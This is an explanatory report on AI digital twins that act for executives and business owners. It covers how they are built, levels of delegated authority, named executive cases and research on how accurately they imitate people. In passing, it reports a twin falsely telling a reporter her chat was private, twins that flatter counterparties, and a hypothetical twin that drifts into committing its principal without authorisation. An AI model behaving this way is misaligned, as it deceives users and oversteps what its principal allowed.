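# Digital twins of business owners and executives acting on their behalf

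## What is a digital twin of a person, and what would it do for an absent owner?

A digital twin of a person is an AI system that draws on one real person's records, such as emails, recordings and past decisions, to speak, answer or decide as that person would. The person it acts for is called its principal. Some company heads already use a twin to deliver remarks or answer staff. A more ambitious version would keep a business running while the owner is away, or take on some of the owner's family duties.

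A digital twin can sound like the owner, decide like the owner, or have the authority to commit the owner, and it can do any one of these without the others. A cloned voice reading a prepared statement sounds like the owner but makes no decisions. An ordinary program with the company's banking password can spend the owner's money without sounding or deciding like the owner.

### From machines to people

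The term comes from manufacturing. In *Digital Twin* (2014), Michael Grieves, a specialist in how manufacturers manage a product from design onwards, described a model with three parts: a physical product, a virtual version of it, and the data connections between them. He dated the idea in that paper to a 2003 course at the University of Michigan, then found an earlier presentation of his own and moved the date back to October 2002 in *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems* (2019). He first called it the Mirrored Spaces Model, and John Vickers of NASA coined "digital twin". Josh Bersin's *Arriving Now….. The Digital Twin* (2025) instead traces the idea to a replica of the Apollo 13 spacecraft that NASA engineers built to work out what had gone wrong. That may be a fair origin for the practice of simulating a machine, but the name and the three-part model came decades later.

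The data connection separates a twin from a drawing. A factory can log the torque on every bolt that holds a fuel pump to an engine, and software can then lay those readings over the design and flag any outside the tolerance. If the virtual engine is wrong, the next reading shows it. Grieves wrote in 2019 that the updates need not be instant, but they have to come often enough that anyone using the twin has current information.

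Max Hancock, in a critical essay in The Drift, dates the turn towards digital twins of people to 2021. In a biomedical paper that year, Wei Shengli judged human twins possible in theory, given the right biosensors, but probably a long way off. *The case for creating an employee “digital twin”* (Pope, 2021), written for ServiceNow, a large software supplier, proposed a business version. This twin would suggest training courses to an employee, or warn a manager that the employee was heading for burnout. The early workplace twin was therefore mostly a way for management to monitor staff. An owner's twin differs in that the person it models commissions it, and everyone else has to deal with it.

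No instrument can measure a person's judgement the way a sensor measures an engine part. Builders have only records of past decisions, such as an email that accepts a late delivery without giving the reason. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, a paper on how to govern such systems, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) point out that people write work emails under time pressure and within a hierarchy, so a system may infer values that the writer does not hold. They add that a fixed snapshot becomes outdated as the person changes, while a twin that keeps updating can drift as new data accumulate.

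The drift occurs because the twin learns from its own output. If it drafts conciliatory replies in its principal's name, those replies join the archive used for its next update, and it becomes more conciliatory still. The digital twin of a factory engine is updated with torque readings from the physical engine, but a growing share of the data used to update a person's twin might come from the twin itself.

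For a person's digital twin, the closest equivalent to a sensor is asking the person the same question again, a check that researchers do use. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, who repeated some of the tasks in a later round. A business owner could test her twin the same way, but the testing takes her time and stops on the day she leaves.

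### How builders make a twin

Building a digital twin starts with collecting records. Bersin, who runs a research and advisory firm and has twins of its 45 or more staff, describes a product from the company Viven that takes in emails, meetings, messages, documents and nearly everything else in the firm's Microsoft account. Users can exclude family and other private messages. His own twin draws on fifteen years of old email. Others start with a smaller, more deliberate selection. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, used his podcast interviews, public writing and a body of internal communications, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026).

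An archive of this kind records many outcomes but few of the reasons behind them. Bloor Research (2026), which sells a personal twin, sensibly tells customers to record "the reasoning behind decisions" as well as their opinions and methods, though this takes much more work than connecting a mailbox. Even then, the twin is incomplete. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation" because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

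The records then have to reach a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, which produces text in response to a written prompt. Builders can put the records in the prompt itself. When a question arrives, software searches the archive for the passages that seem most relevant, a step engineers call retrieval, and adds them to the prompt with an instruction to answer as the person would. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) prints a prompt of this general type, from a study that predicted how a participant would rate a new message. The prompt contains the participant's details, up to seven earlier messages with that participant's ratings, and an instruction to "stay faithful to past ratings". The model itself does not change, so only the text in the prompt makes it a twin of a particular person.

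The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further, adjusting its internal numbers (weights) until its output looks more like the examples. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tunes a small OpenAI model on questions and a person's answers, with added markers for timing and rhythm, so that the model picks up how someone talks as well as what they say. Much fine-tuning in this field uses data from many people rather than one individual; *From Survey Histories* cites a project that trained on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants. That can make a model better at simulating people in general, but few owners will have left enough written decisions for similar training on their data alone.

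Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500 by hiding people's answers and training the model to fill them in. Afterwards, the model followed instructions less well and formatted its replies inconsistently. These problems would be much more serious in a twin that sends payment orders to a bank than in a survey experiment.

The prompt route also has a practical advantage for a business. If flour prices change, someone can replace the old price list in the archive, whereas a price stored in the model's weights is hard to find and remove. Retrieval also lets the software show which document an answer came from. In *From Role to Person*, a paper on twins that stand in for colleagues, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) argue for showing sources because a colleague can check a claim against something the real person wrote but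 not against a model.

A twin's avatar is its face or voice, which is optional and need not decide anything. In IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader* (2026), Mary Hamilton of the consultancy Accenture described making hers from a full 3D scan, a few minutes of recorded speech, and about fifteen seconds of her doing nothing, so that the figure on the screen could idle convincingly. Computing limits left it with crude hair. The avatar has no bearing on the quality of the twin's answers, but it may well affect how readily people believe them.

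So far the twin only produces words. To let it act, builders connect it to tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to pay a named supplier a given sum. A separate program carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes its next step. Software that works in this loop is called an AI agent, so a twin with tools is an AI agent that acts under somebody's name.

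### The bakery, and four levels of delegation

Suppose the owner of a small bakery that sells bread wholesale to cafés and grocers is going away for two weeks. Her head baker can run the ovens but has never dealt with the suppliers or the bank. She leaves behind a twin built from several years of her email and order records, and gives it access to her email, the ordering system and the payment account. People can reach her by phone, though not quickly.

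How much she has handed over depends on what she lets the twin do with that access.

| Level of delegation | What the twin does | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a script | Delivers words the owner wrote or approved | Gives the holiday delivery times on the phone line, in her voice |
| Answers questions | Composes its own replies from her records | Tells a new driver which café takes deliveries at the back door |
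| Recommends | Proposes a decision for a person to make | Advises the head baker to stock up on flour before a price rise |
| Makes commitments | Binds the owner, or does something costly to undo | Orders the flour, pays the invoice, grants a café a discount |

Bonagiri and colleagues use a coarser scale of authority. At the low end, a twin can only make suggestions; in the middle, it carries out bounded tasks such as booking appointments; at the high end, it can use accounts, make transactions and commit to decisions. They would require separate permission before a twin that drafts emails could accept contracts. Andersson and Elmqvist go further, saying a twin should never commit actions on a person's behalf. On that view, the bakery owner may let a twin answer the phone but should not give it access to the payment account.

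Answering questions and making commitments are easy to list as separate tasks, but a single email can do both. If a café asks whether the bakery can supply 400 rolls on Saturday and the twin replies "yes", the café will take that as a promise and cancel its other supplier. The twin could therefore make commitments with the email account alone, even if the owner disconnected the ordering and payment systems before she left. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical case about a team lead called Maya. Her twin drafts her replies, then settles scheduling conflicts, and eventually commits her to deadlines she would have questioned, though nobody decided to give it that power.

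### Why an owner would want one

An owner has limited attention and cannot be in two places at once. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that remote work lets people share their expertise without being physically present, but others can still use it only when those people are available. Allaire opened his twin to Circle's staff because there were more than 1,000 of them and he could not meet them all himself. Half an hour with each would take over 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks.

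Large companies have long hired deputies to cover for absent executives. A small bakery may not be able to afford a deputy, or to find anyone willing to learn the job for two weeks, so the owner may have to close the shop or not go away. The case for a twin is therefore in some ways stronger there than at Circle.

Nobody seems to have shown how large the benefit is. Josh Bersin reports that twins spare his staff calls and meetings, but he is an enthusiastic customer who wrote on the product's launch day, after six months of testing, and he offers no measurements. Hancock is scornful even about industrial twins, and cites productivity gains of one to three percent when Unilever used them to make soap and ice cream. That figure is a poor guide to the benefit of a twin that answers email, but it does show how far results can fall short of enthusiasm.

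Checking the twin's drafts reduces the time it saves. Suppose the bakery owner takes five minutes to answer a message herself and two minutes to check a draft, and has to rewrite one draft in ten. Rewriting adds an average of half a minute per message, so the twin saves her 5 − 2 − 0.5 = 2.5 minutes, or half her time. If she stops checking, it saves the full five minutes, but the bad drafts go out to customers. An owner at her desk can check every draft, but one who is really away needs the twin to reply without her for at least part of the day, when she can't catch its errors before they reach people.

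### A delegate modelled on the principal

Anyone who delegates faces what economists call the principal–agent problem. The delegate (the "agent") may know things that the person delegating (the "principal") does not, or may want something different, and the principal cannot watch everything. The agent in this sense is usually a human, whereas an AI agent is software and a legal agent is a person with the legal power to act for another. A bakery manager might overpay for flour from a cousin's mill, or go home at two and report a full day. Owners respond with bonuses, spot checks and the threat of dismissal.

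A twin has no relatives to favour and earns no wage, but it can still act against its owner's wishes because it is a model of her records. Where those run out, the language model fills the gaps with whatever its general training makes likely, so the twin may act like a plausible bakery owner but not like this one. Bonagiri and colleagues describe an "authorization gap", in which a twin stays within a broad permission and still does something its principal would not have endorsed in the circumstances. For example, a twin told to "reorder flour when stocks are low" could sign a six-month contract at a fixed price when the owner may have meant a few sacks.

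A twin can also end up serving other people's aims. The company that provides it chooses what to optimise, and the imaginary Maya ends up with a style that favours productivity over judgement. Language models also tend to agree with whoever is writing to them, a trait known as sycophancy. Even if no one intended it, a supplier who presses for faster payment may find the twin more obliging than the owner has ever been.

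The owner and the twin now each have information the other lacks. After a week, the twin has handled hundreds of messages that the owner has not read. She knows which café is behind on its rent because its manager told her over coffee, but the twin has no record of this because nobody wrote it down.

Outsiders are less able to help catch a twin's mistakes than a hired manager's. A miller who gets a strange order from a manager can suspect a mistake and call the owner. If the order comes from her twin, Andersson and Elmqvist argue, the miller can't tell whether the twin represents her badly, the miller never knew her real view, or the language model has malfunctioned. They conclude that people cannot learn where such a twin fails, because they have no independent access to the person's real opinion. That seems too strong for a bakery, where the owner comes home, reads the log and says what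 she would have done, but it describes the miller's position fairly well during her two-week absence. Their argument is based on design discussions, not experiments.

Only some of the usual remedies work on a digital twin. Bonuses and the threat of dismissal have no effect on software. Limits on what the twin can access still work, and so do spot checks if somebody is there to make them. At the bakery, the available safeguards are a cap on the payment account and spot checks by the head baker, who has never dealt with the bank.

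## Which executives have used twins, and for what?

Eric Yuan, founder and chief executive of the video-meeting company Zoom, made the proposal closest to what the bakery owner needs. In a June 2024 interview, *The CEO of Zoom wants AI clones in meetings* (Patel, 2024), he talked about sending a digital version of himself to meetings so that he could go to the beach. It would also answer most emails, take phone calls and make business decisions during meetings, according to *Zoom founder Eric Yuan wants ‘digital twins’ to attend meetings for you* (Royle, 2024). That puts it at the highest of the four levels of delegation, where a twin makes commitments.

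In the longer extract in *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan wants AI clones in meetings*, Yuan would still handle the "one or two emails" that his twin has difficulty answering, which only works if the twin can identify them. He also thinks he is a poor negotiator and would adjust his twin to compensate. The adjusted twin might get better prices, but it would be a less faithful copy and could make deals in his absence that he would never have made himself.

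Yuan probably started with meetings because they take up so much of a chief executive's time. Raconteur cites a Harvard Business School study of 27 chief executives, who spent 72% of their time in meetings. Yuan guessed that AI might do 90% of the work in "five or six years", but said that "AI is not there yet".

### What Zoom has released since

Zoom has built several parts of this twin as separate products. One lets users make an avatar in their own likeness and generate a video clip of it reading a transcript aloud. In March 2026 Zoom (2026) also announced avatars for live meetings, but these copy the expressions and the lip and eye movements of a user who is sitting at the computer, so they can't attend in the user's absence.

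Other products do some of a twin's work. Zoom's AI Companion can join a meeting on a user's behalf, but only to transcribe it, summarise it and list the next steps. In June 2026 Zoom launched ZoomMate, an AI agent that carries out follow-up tasks in other companies' software, such as Salesforce, where firms keep customer records (Zoom, 2026). Stone (2026), in *Zoom Launches ZoomMate and AI Productivity Suite*, describes it as attending meetings and completing the related tasks autonomously. ZoomMate is an assistant, and nobody claims that it speaks or decides as its user would.

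Zoom's October 2026 launches went further in the same direction. *AI is everywhere in Zoom product blitz* (Gillin, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that divide up a project and combine their output for a human to review, and a planned assistant that privately suggests answers to someone in a meeting. Another product, Zoom for Business Owners, connects a firm's meetings to its proposals, client work and billing. The bakery owner might well find that useful, but she would still have to attend the meetings herself.

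In 2025 Yuan hoped to be able to send a replica to meetings within twelve months, according to Raconteur. None of these products does that. His larger prediction, a three-day working week, has also slipped a little. In a later interview, summarised in TechRadar's *Zoom CEO calls for end of traditional work schedules*, he said it could arrive in as little as five years, about the same wait he predicted in 2024.

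### Reading a script

The executive twins that the public has seen have mostly read text aloud. Yuan's avatar delivered the opening comments of Zoom's first-quarter earnings webinar, where the company presents its results to investors. Raconteur dates this to May 2025. Burleigh (2026), in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead*, dates it to 2026, but she wrote in April, before that year's May webinar, so 2025 is more likely.

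Burleigh writes mainly about Sam Sidhu, chief executive of Customers Bank in the United States. On an earnings call in April 2026, analysts listened to Sidhu's AI clone for about thirty minutes without knowing it was a clone. Sidhu then told them that his prepared remarks had been "delivered by my AI clone, not read by me". He claimed only that the clone read the remarks, although Burleigh's headline describes it as leading the call. Companies write such remarks in advance, so the clone had nothing to decide. Sidhu was on the call himself, so it wasn't covering for an absence either. He said he wanted to draw attention to the bank's adoption of AI, which includes a multi-year contract with OpenAI, and the clone clearly worked as publicity.

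In 2025, an AI version of Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna, appeared in a video about the company's first-quarter earnings.

The marketing chief of the cloud-storage company Wasabi could not attend a board meeting, so he "presented" through a video of his avatar, according to The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me*, a reprint of a New York Times article by Sarah Kessler. The board had nobody to question about the presentation. He could have achieved much the same effect with a memo or a video of himself filmed the day before.

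Speaking to colleagues in their own language may be a better reason to use an avatar. Another Wasabi marketing executive used hers to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese. Steve Rafferty, who runs Zoom's business across Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific, used his to open a quarterly meeting in fluent French. He told Raconteur that the tool could not yet answer questions, so French colleagues who had any still had to wait for him to answer them himself.

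### Answering questions

Jeremy Allaire's twin at Circle is the clearest example of an executive twin that composes its own replies. It began as a writing assistant that he built with Anthropic's Claude and called the "Jeremy Allaire skill". He liked its drafts so much that he opened it to the whole staff. He told The Star that any employee can talk to it before bringing something to him.

The twin could filter ideas as well as answer questions. If it tells an employee that Allaire would not be interested in an idea, the employee may drop a good idea without Allaire ever hearing about it. The twin would then be working at the third level, recommending a decision, although Allaire describes it only as a way to have "a dialogue with me". He has offered his own good impression of the twin as evidence, but no figures on how often the staff use it or how often it misrepresents his views.

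Meta was building a similar twin of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in April 2026. Burleigh, citing the Financial Times, writes that it would learn from his mannerisms, tone, public statements and views on company strategy, and that staff would be able to ask it questions and get feedback. She does not mention anyone at Meta using it yet.

Klarna's marketing chief built an AI replica of himself so that employees could vent to it about budget cuts, according to Mattes (2026) in *Boss Created An AI Version Of Himself*. If the account is right, staff could complain to the twin, but it could not restore the budget. The article appeared on a relationships and entertainment site, so its details deserve some caution.

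Smaller businesses have had mixed results. Lenny Rachitsky, who has a popular podcast and newsletter about product management, sends people who want his advice to his digital twin, Lennybot. It has about 100 conversations a day, which would take him more than eight hours at five minutes each. Kessler called it about an imaginary peanut-brittle company and said her customers were children. In a voice much like Rachitsky's, it disagreed and told her she was selling to their parents. Plenty of marketers would have given the same sensible advice, so the call is better evidence that Lennybot sounds like Rachitsky than that it thinks like him. Rachitsky made Lennybot with software from Delphi, a company he advises.

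Adam Dorrell, chief executive of the customer-survey software company CustomerGauge, trained a twin on about two million words of his material. He was impressed with it and wanted it to answer questions from potential buyers, but it never caught on. "It seems that human interaction is still a thing in 2026," he told Kessler. Lou Shipley, a former technology chief executive who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered his twin to students because he has more than 500 of them and limited office hours, but they wanted to meet him instead. Their disappointment is more convincing than most of the praise for twins because both men had reason to hope theirs would work.

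The difference may come from what people want from the conversation. An employee at Circle with a question about strategy mainly wants an answer, while a buyer or a student may want a particular person's attention. At the bakery, the twin would probably satisfy a driver asking which door to use, but probably not a café owner complaining about late deliveries.

Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, told Axios that he probably wouldn't clone himself (*Executives love to clone themselves*, 2025). Box is working on AI agents that hold the knowledge of a whole company. Such an agent might also suit the bakery better, since answering the driver's question about a café's back door doesn't require an imitation of the owner.

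### Meetings, drafts and "decisions"

Axios also reported that executives send clones to important video meetings in their place. Sam Liang, chief executive of the transcription company Otter, was the only named executive whose plans it described in any detail. He said he was often double-booked or triple-booked. His "Meeting Avatar" was only a prototype in June 2025. It was eventually supposed to answer questions and join the discussion, which would place it at the second level, or perhaps higher if people took its answers as his agreement.

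Dan Thompson, chief executive of Sensay, a startup that sells AI replicas of employees, made a bolder claim when he told Raconteur that his own twin already makes some decisions. His example was a morning at an embassy, where he spent two hours sorting out a visa while his twin drafted replies to his email. No replies went out until he got back to his inbox, where he had to read each draft and "decide whether to hit send or edit". The twin may well save him hours a day, as he estimates, but in this example Thompson still made the decisions.

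Mark Thomas, president of the technology-governance firm Escoute Consulting, has built a twin of himself but is more cautious. He told IT Brew that twins are not yet ready to deal directly with clients and employees, which would imply that Allaire opened his to the staff too soon. Thomas sees chief financial officers and chief risk officers using twins to help them make decisions and examine risks, which is the third level, with the executive still involved. Helen Poitevin of the research firm Gartner is more open to letting staff consult a leader's twin, because it can help them understand how a busy leader would approach a task.

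Thomas and Allaire may disagree less than they seem to. A twin that tells an employee what Allaire has said about a subject is much less risky than one that approves the employee's budget. But Thomas is right to worry about clients, who have less chance than colleagues to check an odd answer with the real executive and more reason to treat it as the company's word.

### Standing in for someone on leave

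Most of these twins help executives who are busy, but the research firm Bloor says it has used twins for people who were away or leaving. According to HCAMag's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, one employee's twin covered a maternity leave without a temporary hire, and an analyst used another to manage a phased retirement. These cases are the closest to the bakery owner's two weeks, but they are also among the hardest to judge because the evidence comes from the company that makes and sells the twins.

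Bloor's programme grew out of Digital Richard, a twin of its chief analyst, Richard Skellett. He started building it three years before HCAMag's article, using ChatGPT to capture his meetings, research, presentations and ways of reasoning through a problem. The twin answers in text at any hour, and Skellett's colleagues now rarely come to him directly. Bloor offers every new employee a twin of their own.

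The twin may well have covered the maternity leave effectively, but colleagues may also have taken on the harder tasks, or some of the work may have waited. HCAMag's article doesn't include what the twin did, how long the leave lasted or how many mistakes anyone found. To separate the twin's contribution from everyone else's, Bloor would need to publish a log of the tasks and who finished each one.

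Bloor Research's sales presentation, *Digital Me* (2026), gives some idea of how the company divides the work. The twin "handles the repeatable" and the human keeps the highest-value tasks. That split is sensible when the human is available, but during a maternity leave, either a colleague took over those tasks or nobody did them.

The phased retirement is an easier test than the maternity leave, because someone who still works two or three days a week can correct what the twin wrote on the other days. An employee on maternity leave should not have to do that, so a colleague has to check the twin's work and may not know her job well enough to spot a subtle mistake.

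The bakery owner's absence also removes the person who would normally approve the twin's proposals. An employee's twin can be useful without any power to commit the company, because her manager can still sign contracts and approve payments while she is on leave. Even if Bloor's cover was a complete success, it would only show that a twin can help with an absent employee's tasks while her employer stays in charge.

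Skellett told HCAMag that his twin is "100 times faster than me" and also that it is like 500 Richards. *Digital Me* promises customers "500x the output", but Bloor offers no measurements to support any of these figures. Skellett also said that Digital Richard makes "choices", not decisions, and that he hardly ever disagrees with them when he looks at them. If he looks at them before anyone acts, the twin is only making recommendations. His agreement is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because he sees the twin's answer first and may find it persuasive. He could avoid this by writing down his own answer before comparing it with the twin's.

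The idea of using a twin for holiday cover is older than Bloor's examples. Josh Bersin's *Digital Twins, Digital Employees, And Agents Everywhere* (2024) suggested that a company could combine five years of an employee's email with internal documents and two years of service-call logs to make a twin that could carry on the employee's work during a vacation. Bersin also gave a working example from a large insurer, but that AI agent had learned how to process claims and did not model a particular person.

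Other firms may follow Bloor, though HCAMag expects widespread use to be a couple of years away for most organisations. They will also have to decide who owns an employee's twin. Bloor's Hamilton argues in *‘Digital Me’ is turning human capability into corporate assets* that the employer should not automatically own it.

### Has any twin made commitments unattended?

None of these accounts documents a twin that paid a bill, signed a contract or dismissed someone without a person approving it first. Companies may have tried this and kept quiet, especially if it went badly. But the people in these accounts like to talk about their twins, and several of them sell the technology, so they would probably have told the public if a twin had safely run part of a business for a fortnight.

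Thomas comes closest to letting a twin make decisions for him. He says his twin has "decision rights" and must pass decisions above a set threshold to a human, which implies that it can settle smaller matters alone. He gives no example of it doing so, and he would not let it deal with clients or employees, so these matters are presumably internal.

Twins that answer questions unattended are much more common, and they can cause trouble without signing anything or having access to a bank account. Dara Ladjevardian, chief executive of Delphi, links to his own twin in his email signature. When an Axios reporter asked it whether he could see their chat, it replied that the conversation was totally private. She learned that this was false only because she was about to interview the real Ladjevardian, who told her that he could read the chats and that the twin's answer was probably a "bug".

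Products from autumn 2026 would put twins into more conversations of this kind. Fusemachines, an AI company, announced an "AI Twin" meant to put digital staff in meetings, according to Disrupts' *Fusemachines unveils AI Twin to put digital staff in meetings* (2026), which an AI system drafted from the company's announcement. Stoller's *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (October 2026) describes TwinCafe, where job seekers make a twin from their résumé and work samples for recruiters to question. Its founder, Ashutosh Garg, who also runs the recruitment-software company Eightfold AI, imagines recruiters sending AI agents to do the questioning, in which case a company could reject a candidate because of a conversation that no human took part in.

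## Does a twin speak and decide as the person would?

An executive who lets staff question her twin relies on it to sound like her and to reach the conclusions she would reach, but it may only sound like her. In an interview that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted from Harvard Business Review, Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier, described reading answers that a chatbot had written in his name. None of them struck him as unlike himself, but at times he thought, "I kind of disagree". He could trace those answers to things he had written before, but the chatbot had lost the context.

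### Fooling colleagues and friends

Foster's chatbot came from an early experiment on whether AI can pass for a particular person. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on his earlier communications, including Slack messages, emails and public statements. The researchers collected questions for Foster from 105 Zapier employees, who then tried to tell his answers from the chatbot's. The employees correctly identified the chatbot's answers 59% of the time.

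Guessing at random would have given 50%. If the employees recognised some of the chatbot's answers and guessed at the rest, they recognised only about 18%, because 0.18 + (0.82 × 0.5) = 0.59. People who had worked at Zapier for three years or more scored 62%, against 58% for newer staff, but with so few employees that gap may be due to chance.

The employees also rated answers as less helpful when they believed the chatbot had written them, even if Foster had. This may reflect prejudice against AI, or employees may have guessed that a machine wrote an answer because they found it unhelpful. A second study, with 218 people in the United States, separated these explanations by labelling the answers. Participants read answers from earnings calls, some real and some from an AI imitating the chief executives, and gave lower ratings to those labelled as AI, whoever had written them. Disclosing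 that an answer comes from a twin will therefore probably lose some goodwill, however good the answer is.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players, a friend and someone impersonating that friend, and has to say which is the friend. They discuss an invented problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't ask about a shared memory. When all the players were human, interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from chance. Fooling someone's friends in a short typed chat may therefore be easier than it sounds.

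The researchers then built an AI impersonator of their lead author from ten years of messages, a personality test and a short autobiography, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. His friends chose the AI over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real man over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and both concern one man, so the players' comments are more useful than the scores. The AI overused his emojis and repeated his catchphrases. It also failed to react when a friend called it incompetent, although the real man "would've pushed back". This may be partly because it was instructed to stay on topic. Extra emojis would do the bakery little harm, but a twin that gives way to suppliers could cost it money.

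Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a separate project, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances. In that project, fine-tuning was better at capturing a person's everyday chat style, while methods that looked up old messages were better on opinions and preferences, so the twin that sounds most like the bakery owner may not be the one that matches her opinions most often.

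Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, gave models a person's past messages and had them pick that person's real reply from four options. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, was right 76.2% of the time on average, against 25% for guessing. But that average includes characters from eight out-of-copyright novels, which the models may well have read in training. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 53.9% on real social-media users, where the wrong options were other users' real replies. Writing a reply from scratch was even harder. Another model, acting as judge, picked the imitation as the best match in at most 48.5% of cases. The models were strongest on word choice and consistent opinions, and weakest on tone and remembering personal details.

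### Comparing answers

Researchers test a twin's judgement by asking the twin and the person the same questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) did this in 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. They built each twin by prompting GPT-4.1 with the person's earlier answers from that dataset, about 128,000 characters covering background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The people and their twins then answered new questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare, such as how likely they were to apply for a certain job or share a certain article.

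The main measure is accuracy, which for a single answer is

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ range of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the distance is 1 and the range is 6, so accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. Researchers average this over all people and questions. The measure is generous, because a program that answered 4 to every question would never be off by more than 3 points and so would never score below 0.5.

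Peng and colleagues therefore compared the full twins with three cruder substitutes.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Share of the gap between random and perfect | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 32% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 32% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 28% | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |

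The twins scored 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. The twins therefore closed about 32% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, or (0.748 − 0.629) / (1 − 0.629). A model given no information about the person closed 28%, so nearly all of the twins' improvement over chance came from the model's general knowledge of people. The full twins were not significantly more accurate than twins made from 14 facts such as age, income and political party.

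The personal data helped more with correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each answer is still one point too high. The average correlation was only 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the link between height and intelligence.

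### Five ways the twins went wrong

The twins were too similar to each other. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented. Peng and colleagues call this insufficient individuation. The twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers were even closer to those of twins given only demographic facts. A twin of the bakery owner with the same fault would behave like the model's stereotype of a woman of her age and income who runs a bakery.

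The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, a distortion the researchers call representation bias. Executives may therefore get slightly better twins than most people would.

The other two distortions push answers in a particular direction. One is ideological bias. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more likely than their principals to say that people are fair and can be trusted, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by targeted advertising. The other is hyper-rationality, which means that twins knew facts their principals didn't and avoided mistakes their principals made. The twins also matched people less well where one answer was more socially acceptable than another, and they seemed to lean towards the acceptable one. An owner's twin with these habits might give credit too readily, or put off telling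 a café that its account is closed.

### Why 0.72 can become 0.88

Reports on twins often give much higher figures because they allow for human inconsistency. People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice, so it seems unfair to expect a twin to match them perfectly. Test–retest normalisation divides the twin's accuracy by the human ceiling, which is the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that the twins in the original Twin-2K-500 study scored 0.717, or 87.7% of the human ceiling, implying a ceiling of about 0.82.

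The adjustment raises the score to account for human inconsistency but doesn't subtract the score that random guessing would earn. If random answers scored 0.63 on those questions, as they did in the later studies, dividing by 0.82 would raise their score to 0.77. The twins' score of 0.72 would then be a little under half of the way from chance to a person's own consistency ((0.72 − 0.63) / (0.82 − 0.63) ≈ 0.47). Someone who hears that a twin is "88% as accurate as the person" would probably imagine a much better result.

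The best-known result of this kind has the same weakness. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and reported a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on a standard social survey. Twins given only demographic facts reached 0.74, so the interviews helped. The interview-based twins scored 0.66 on economic games, which are closer to business decisions than opinion questions are.

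Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found a more basic problem with accuracy scores, which is that a method can outscore a language model without using any information about the person. In four public datasets, they compared each model's predictions with a rule that always gave the other participants' average answer. The rule scored higher every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. It can't be used for a brand-new question, though, because it needs other people's answers.

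They then divided people's answers into parts. Take the bakery owner's reply to a café that asks for more time to pay. Part of it is what most owners would say, and part is her general tendency to be lenient or strict. The rest is specific to the question. For example, she may be easygoing about most things but strict about late payment. In Twin-2K-500, where participants answered some questions twice about four weeks apart, 61.2% of the variation around the average answer was stable. Of that, 54.8 percentage points were specific to the question and 6.4 came from general tendencies. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

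An owner needs a twin mainly for these question-specific views, because she can ask an ordinary chatbot what most bakers would do about a late payment.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models mostly haven't made twins more accurate on survey questions. Peng and colleagues found GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro no better than GPT-4.1. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer models that anyone can download. Their accuracy on Twin-2K-500 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as the original twins. However, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known quirks in human decisions, while the others reproduced 5 to 7. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models stayed close to population averages on personality questionnaires, with GPT-4 a partial exception.

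Fine-tuning made the twins' answers almost as varied as people's, but the answers matched their principals less well. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the share of variation that the twins explained through question-specific views fell from 4.31 points to 1.71.

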